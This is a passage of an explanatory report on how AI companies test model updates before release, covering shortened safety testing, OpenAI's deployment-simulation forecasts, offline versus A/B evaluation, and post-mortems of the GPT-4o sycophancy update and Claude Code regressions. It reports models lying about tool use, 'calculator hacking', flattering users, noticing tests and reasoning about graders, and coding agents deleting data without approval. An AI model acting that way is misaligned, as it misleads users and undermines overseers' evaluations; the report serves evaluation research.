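The risk seems tolerable for this product. Tab proposes a few lines of code, the programmer sees them before accepting, and a bad version might last only hours. But the approach has the same danger GitHub met when it aimed for a high acceptance rate with Copilot. If the live reward is slightly wrong, each round of training pushes the model further in the wrong direction while the live numbers improve. A fixed offline test that users' clicks can't influence would be a useful check, even if it covered only a small part of what the product does.

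If a model could help with a cyberattack, training it this way would mean releasing versions that nobody had assessed. None of the three companies' severe-risk policies makes an explicit exception for small, continuous updates. The companies would have to treat each update as an incremental change and rely on noticing when the changes had added up.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight OpenAI staff and outside testers, who said they would normally have had several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. OpenAI had given GPT-4's testers six months, and they had found some concerning capabilities only after two months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI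 push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

Besides the complaint about time, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays the Financial Times' finding that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two more specific criticisms.

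OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with fine-tuned versions of its models, such as one given extra training on biology. These tests give a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of a model, but they are expensive because they need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave none for its newer models.

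The second criticism was that OpenAI sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model (a checkpoint) and then kept training it before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard requires methods such as fine-tuning.

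OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework a few days later, on 15 April. The framework says testers should match their methods to the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to publish. Under that rule, a model that OpenAI keeps on its own computers may not need the fine-tuned test. The rule is defensible, but it is narrower than the commitment in the report, and it came just as OpenAI was under pressure to keep up with its competitors.

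OpenAI could easily check part of the claim about checkpoints by running the automated tests on both versions and publishing the difference. Matching scores would be good evidence that the abilities those tests measure hadn't changed, but not that the versions were the same in other ways. Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. That was a different sort of change, because OpenAI had deliberately retrained the model, which altered its manner rather than its dangerous abilities. Still, the update makes "nearly identical" a weak reassurance unless OpenAI specifies what it compared.

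### Less time or less testing?

Automation can shorten testing without reducing the amount done. For example, a company would need 139 days to run 20,000 ten-minute trials one after another, but less than seven hours to run them 500 at a time. This could partly explain how OpenAI went from months of testing to days. Testers of later models could also start with tests that GPT-4's testers had to invent.

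Other kinds of testing are much harder to speed up. A laboratory study takes at least as long as its experiments. People who explore a new model for unknown dangers need time to learn how it behaves, try an attack, see it fail and try something else. GPT-4's testers reportedly found concerning capabilities only after two months, and a company can't easily replace two months of learning with five days of work by twelve times as many people. A later team might find similar problems sooner because it knows where to look, but this helps least when the new model has an ability that no earlier model had.

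Counting the days before release can also understate how long a model was tested, because a developer can study it throughout training and use the last few days only to confirm what it already knows. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), by August 2026 the company required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, its model for everyday work. It estimated that this monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring looks for bad behaviour and doesn't measure how much a model could help an attacker, but it provides evidence about the model that a count of days before release would leave out.

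For the 2025 models, the claim about resources and thoroughness is the strongest part of the Financial Times report, because automation doesn't explain it away, but it is also the hardest to check. The sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted more time for their own work, while OpenAI had an interest in defending its schedule. Neither side gave the number of trials or the hours of expert work on GPT-4 and on o3, which would settle more of the dispute than the dates do.

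### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have less time for testing than a company's own staff because they can't start until the company gives them access. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested o3 before its release in April 2025. It wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software, and it thought more effort would probably bring out better performance. METR's results were therefore more useful as a minimum than as an estimate of what o3 could do.

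In late January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden goals, access to Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. Apollo's first tests found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo could learn little from its good behaviour. Learning more would have required new experiments and a significant amount of time, so Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card and released the model.

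Apollo needed time to design different tests, so running the same ones faster wouldn't have helped. Outside evaluators probably need new tests more often as models change, and a company that releases every four weeks will often have a new model ready before the evaluators have finished designing tests for the last one.

Companies have made few commitments to outside testing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it will work with third parties on independent capability tests if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and even then only "when available and feasible". It guarantees them no minimum number of days. Under its 2026 governance framework, outside evaluations are part of the additional evidence OpenAI considers when judging whether a model has reached a threshold.

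## How well do tests before release predict behaviour after it?

The case for fast release depends on pre-release tests predicting how a model will behave once it is live. OpenAI has tested a version of this premise on its own models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes deployment simulation, which replays recent real conversations using a candidate model to forecast its behaviour after release. The researchers then compared the forecasts with how the models behaved with users.

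### How deployment simulation works

Many safety tests use prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were likely to make a model fail. These prompts can show that a model is capable of a bad reply, but not how often users will get one. Deployment simulation uses ordinary conversations instead, in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
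2. The candidate writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the instructions for the graders, and count. If the graders flag 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on live conversations and compare the two rates.

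Each simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

Forecasting a rate has the advantage that live results can show the forecast was wrong. It's hard to say what live result would contradict a score of 96% on a set of difficult prompts.

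### The design of the study

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 are from GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

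The researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with file attachments. The main results are therefore about consumer chat. (A separate experiment, described below, covers coding agents.)

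They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used them in system cards and launch decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The second assumed that each fault would be as common with the new model as with the old one.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because the team preregistered them, publicly recording its forecasts and statistical tests before it saw the results. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team didn't look at the live results until the next day, so it couldn't have tuned the forecasts to fit them. But the live data came from 12 to 26 March, so the revised forecasts covered a period that had already ended.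 For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team ran the simulation retrospectively.

### Forecasting the direction of change

In 13 cases, the live rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

These cases come from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right all four times and the difficult prompts twice. The difficult prompts were wrong six times overall, including three times on extremism. No model had given an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is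 about as good as tossing a coin.

Before a release, a company knows which changes the simulation forecasts, but not which rates will change a lot. Going by the rates in the study, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both misses were for GPT-5.2, and one could have led to a wrong release decision. The simulation forecast that help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

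This is still a promising record. The simulation needs no specially written prompts, and its forecasts of large changes were usually right.

### Forecasting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.67 per 100,000. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that all the points fell on a rising straight line.

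Faults that were common in the last model are usually common in the next one too, so someone who assumed that nothing would change could also predict well. For GPT-5.4, that assumption has a median error of about 1.5× and a correlation of 0.87, based on the published rates, compared with about 1.5× and 0.88 for the simulation.

The preregistered test came to a similar conclusion. It scored each forecast by

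−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of live replies checked and K is the number that the graders flagged. A lower score is better, and a forecast scores badly if it makes the actual count surprising. The researchers averaged the scores across categories and calculated how often chance alone would produce an average advantage at least as large (the p-value). They published the results for three stages of the work:

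| Forecasts | Categories where simulation beat "no change" | p | Categories where it beat difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. OpenAI made only the March forecasts before the release, and they were not clearly more accurate than either alternative.

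The team made the corrections in the last row after seeing the live results. It had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a worse forecast than it was. Another mistake had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues write that, because of the timing, nobody should describe the simulation's remaining win over difficult prompts as confirmatory. They published all three stages. OpenAI's summary compares the simulation with the alternatives only on the large changes, where the simulation did well.

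The formula gives most weight to common faults, so a few categories had a lot of influence on the result. Here are three of the best forecasts and three of the worst, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
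| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A company relying on it would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but the problem tripled.

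Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Low forecasts are the more serious error when deciding whether to release a model, because they can pass a model that should have failed, whereas high forecasts delay a good one.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any remaining difference between the simulated and live rates must come from the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same. The researchers could measure the effect of the changed conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old GPT-5.2 conversations with its replies to new ones.

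Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask.

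But GPT-5.4 was the next model in the same series and could do much the same things as GPT-5.2. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will ask for things that aren't in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after such a change.

Live rates also change between releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though some of this variation might come from changes to the system prompt. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, but now think the most recent weeks would have been better. The variation also makes the live check less certain, because a fault that becomes 30% more common after a release may not be due to the new model.

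The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on very little. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release, but the researchers knew about it when they ran the audit. It was also fairly common. They found no other new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during the period, so there was nothing else for the audit to catch or miss. (OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure faults that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.)

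### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real user. The researchers measured this evaluation awareness for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

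| Measure | Live traffic | Simulation | Older tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

The separate copy usually identified the older tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

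Oddly, the model showed less awareness in the simulation than with real users. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises make a model suspicious, and that these also happen in real use.

This is probably the method's clearest success, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the forecasts were, but the result is for chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation of coding work done by the company's own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that the original traffic came from a mix of models, so the comparison isn't exact.

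Astra produced 34 serious flags in the 54,218 simulated tasks, and Sol produced 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it noticed the test, but a model can notice a test without writing that it has.

### Simulating an agent's tools

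Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent might read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on the state of other systems at that moment. OpenAI can't let an untested model act on those systems, because it might do the damage the test is supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, using work done with GPT-5.4 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The simulating model had access to the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

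To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result depends on how good the judge is. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, but a stronger judge might still notice more. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI used the newer Sol as the judge, and the simulated version won about 42% of the time. A simulation can also look realistic and still give the wrong rates of misbehaviour, so it is more reassuring that the simulated rates were close to the real ones when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks.

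### Public conversations and outside checks

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because they don't have OpenAI's private conversations. The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The people who contributed them got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting others publish their chats.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat predictions were also right about which of two models was better on a given fault 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old.

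Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but not for much else. Six faults connected with tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

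Outside auditors also can't read a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also covered, the two rankings were nearly identical. Petri uses invented scenarios to look for dangerous behaviour, so it isn't obvious why ordinary chats should give the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal something about a model's general safety or Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults. They also concede that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models.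 Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out bias.

No independent group appears to have replicated the deployment simulation study. OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations, the graders and the analysis. Another AI company could repeat the whole procedure on its own traffic, which would be more informative than further results from OpenAI.

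### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the method's use in a real release. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same old conversations and compared their simulated fault rates. If the simulation underestimates a fault by the same proportion for both models, the error cancels out in the comparison.

OpenAI forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad mental-health replies to fall by about 40%. It judged that the rise in sexual content didn't change the model's overall risk. These were the only statistically significant changes in disallowed content, but OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories, so either change could be due to chance. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the shift from difficult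 prompts to ordinary traffic, since he cares more about how often a model produces hateful replies in practice than about whether someone can trick it into producing one.

OpenAI forecast that Sol, when used as a coding agent, would take more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. The company saw increases of similar size when its staff used the model. However, some of the simulated tasks used in the forecast came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol.

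OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5. It reported that it couldn't check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. It had good reasons to improve the simulation, but a company that does this before every release may never find out how good its forecasts are.

### Do better offline scores mean better A/B results?

Deployment simulation forecasts faults, but for everyday quality a company wants to know whether a candidate that scores better offline will also do better in an A/B test. The evidence on this is mixed, and there is less of it than advocates' confidence would suggest.

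Offline tests and A/B tests can disagree even when both work perfectly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which people ask a model for help with two emails. The old and new models both write a usable routine email 90% of the time, but the new model's are more often excellent. The new model succeeds with 70% of difficult emails and the old one with 30%. People start with a routine email and ask for a difficult one next only if the first reply is excellent. Otherwise, they ask for another routine email. Averaged over the two requests, the new model succeeds 81% of the time and the old one 87%. The new model is at least as good at every task, but it scores lower in the A/B test because people give it harder work.

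In this example, the new model wins in an offline replay because both models get the same requests. That result is correct, and the A/B test is misleading unless the company separates easy requests from hard ones. But sometimes the change in people's behaviour is what matters. A model that makes people depend on it might look fine in a replay of single replies. Earlier research on recommendation systems similarly found that people change their behaviour to get better recommendations later.

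Li also shows that a company can ignore the problem if the offline gain is large compared with how much the mix of requests might shift and how unevenly the new model performs across types of request. The company would then choose the same model with either method. It can estimate all three quantities from past data before deciding whether to run an A/B test.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at the music company Spotify, asks what a company would need to know to skip A/B tests. It would need to know whether past changes that raised the offline score also improved the online result, and it can only learn this from many past changes for which it has both numbers. Schultzberg points out that people usually validate an offline evaluation by checking that its grader agrees with human judges, which doesn't answer this question.

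He illustrates the calculation with a customer-support agent. Past changes moved the offline score by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. They moved the share of problems solved by 0.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the two true effects is about 0.77, and the offline measurement has a standard error of 1 point. If a new change moves the offline score by x points, the expected online effect is

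0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance that a change it ships doesn't help. The expected effect must then be at least 1.645 × 0.22 ≈ 0.36 points, so x must be at least 3.8. Only about 7% of changes would score that high. By the same rule, the company could reject about 2.5% of changes without a test, and it would still need an A/B test for the other 90%.

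This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to skip A/B tests, because a correlation of 0.77 is already high. The company could ship more changes if it accepted more risk or only wanted to rule out serious harm. A more precise offline test would help a little, but it couldn't remove the uncertainty about how offline gains translate into online ones.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real changes from the archive of Upworthy, a website known for testing many headlines for the same story. The offline score was only weakly related to the online result, even though both measurements were precise, and the rule required an A/B test for all 183. A company shouldn't assume a strong relationship it hasn't measured, though a result for headlines doesn't show that offline scores for chatbots are equally weak.

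*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger correlation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model, scored proposed product strategies, and its overall score had a correlation of 0.67 with A/B test results. Its correctness score had a slightly higher correlation, 0.74. If one picked a successful and an unsuccessful strategy at random, the successful one would have the higher overall score 87% of the time. That would be very useful for deciding which ideas to test first, but both correlations are below the 0.77 in Schultzberg's example, where most changes still needed a test.

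(Noise makes observed correlations look weaker than the true ones. In Schultzberg's example, the true relationship explains 60% of the variation in online effects, but a company that compared its raw measurements would find 24%.)

### Calibrating the graders

A model that grades other models' answers can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose an old support agent solves 70% of problems and a new one solves 65%. The grader approves 95% of the good answers from both. It also approves 10% of the old agent's bad answers, but 40% of the new agent's, because the new one writes more persuasively. The old agent scores 69.5% and the new one about 76%, so the worse agent appears 6 points better. More test questions would make these scores more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking. Schultzberg shows that if the grader is equally accurate for both versions, it changes the size of the difference but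 not its direction.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that 95% confidence intervals computed from raw, uncalibrated grader scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, when they should contain it about 95% of the time. It proposes getting trusted labels for a small share of the answers, learning how the grader's scores relate to those labels, and checking that the relationship still holds for each new candidate. This calibrates the scores only to the trusted labels, so if experts provide the labels, the company still has to find out whether the answers experts prefer lead to better results for users.

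Some companies sell graders that they say can predict the winner of an A/B test from two web page designs. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) explains why the accuracy figures for these graders can be worthless. In published collections of A/B tests, the new design usually wins, because teams test designs they believe in and the people who compile the collections like to show successes. A grader that always picks the new design is therefore right 75% to 85% of the time, but it can't help anyone choose. The paper's own grader had mostly negative results in six weeks of preregistered tests. One way of using it held up, in which the grader gives no answer when its confidence is low, but the test on new data was inconclusive.

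### Keeping a record

A company has good reason to trust an offline score when it has recorded the predictions it made from such scores and later checked whether they were right. The record should include a simple alternative forecast, such as "no change" or "the new version always wins", because the score adds little if the simple forecast is equally accurate. It should also cover one kind of change at a time, because twenty accurate forecasts about prompt changes are weak evidence that the company can predict how a wholly new model will behave.

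Such a record becomes harder to keep once offline tests work well enough for a company to ship changes without A/B tests. The company stops learning how those changes would have done in an A/B test, so the relationship between offline and online results could weaken without anyone noticing. Schultzberg suggests still running A/B tests on a random share of the approved changes. If the company chose which ones to test, it would mainly pick the doubtful ones and learn little about those it was confident in. To learn how often it rejects good changes, it would also have to test a few rejected ones, though not a model rejected as dangerous.

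These audits take up some of the time that the gate saved. A company that ships 50 changes a year and audits a tenth of them would run five A/B tests a year. That is enough to notice over a few years that offline gains have stopped leading to online ones, but not enough to find a serious fault that gets past the gate once in 50 releases.

Deployment simulation is easier to check, because the company can run the same graders on live traffic after every release. When it builds a new version of the simulation, it only has to keep the old version and its graders running for one more release. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-5.5, it could have improved its method and still found out whether the earlier forecasts were right.

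## Why have updates that passed their tests gone wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of updates that passed their checks and then made a product worse. Three of these accounts cover seven separate faults in total. They are good evidence of how a false pass (a gate approving a candidate that has a serious fault) happens, but not of how often, because neither company publishes how many of its updates went well or how many bad ones its tests stopped.

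### Flattery in ChatGPT, April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

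User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those used for launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, and its published rules for its models prohibited flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) points out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI could therefore have foreseen this fault and tested for it.

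Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, and their account of the A/B test is more detailed than OpenAI's. Engineers made many versions of the update, used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful, and tested those on users. One version, which the company called HH, stood out because people preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

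So the online A/B test failed too. It correctly showed that people liked HH, but OpenAI took this as evidence that HH was better for them. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The test also wasn't independent of the training, because training had pushed the model towards replies that get a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings were one of the measures OpenAI looked at in the test.

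*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that choosing models by A/B test can favour those that keep people coming back over those that help them. The post also suggests that A/B tests have had little effect so far, because each one supplies only one bit of information, for or against a proposed update. Training on ratings supplies far more, so it was probably the larger cause here.

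OpenAI had a warning before launch, but accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some of its expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. If the people who approved the launch did know about it, they released the model despite a specific warning about sycophancy.

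Users noticed at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more serious examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, GG from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in flattery. The rest remained for more than three months, until GPT-5, a less flattering model, became the default in August. GG's sycophancy also means that the A/B test had probably compared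 HH with a version that already flattered people.

OpenAI made behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates. It has kept at least part of that last promise. In its *Model release notes* for January 2026, OpenAI announced a small change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. There is less public evidence about the technical fixes. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of them and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to check them.

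### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic traced the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 to three changes in the program around the models, not to any change in the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic decided that the gain in speed was worth the loss. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. An A/B test might have worked better than the offline tests here, because Anthropic did not know how much users would mind the loss.

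On 26 March, Anthropic changed how it handled sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of each conversation so that it can process the next message with less computation, but the copy expires after an hour. The company meant to reduce users' cost of resuming by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, at that point. A bug made the program keep deleting it at every later step of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, because the constant deletions made the temporary copies unusable.

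This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

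Anthropic calls these stale sessions a corner case, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had 11 of them open when he read the explanation and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Test designers have to guess how people normally use a product, and people who test software for an afternoon may rarely leave a session open overnight.

Anthropic added the length limit on 16 April. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic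 doesn't report how many other evaluations showed no drop, so the 3% could partly reflect chance, though the same result on two models makes that less likely.

Anthropic knew from its tests that lower effort would reduce quality somewhat, but it says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix all three problems. It began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. Each fault affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*.

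InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms match. Examining how Claude worked may have helped, because an agent can start working carelessly well before it fails many more tasks.

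Afterwards, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, soak periods, and more staff using the exact public version. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had enough of the surrounding code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one known bug, and a reviewer that raises hundreds of false alarms could also pass it.

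### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic traced the degraded answers of summer 2025 to three separate faults in the systems that run Claude.

From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across machines made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many more, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too.

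On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault affected how models choose the next token (a word or part of one). A language model calculates a probability for every possible token and then picks among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed was the underlying problem and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the software that prepares programs for those chips. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic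 removed the faulty code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September.

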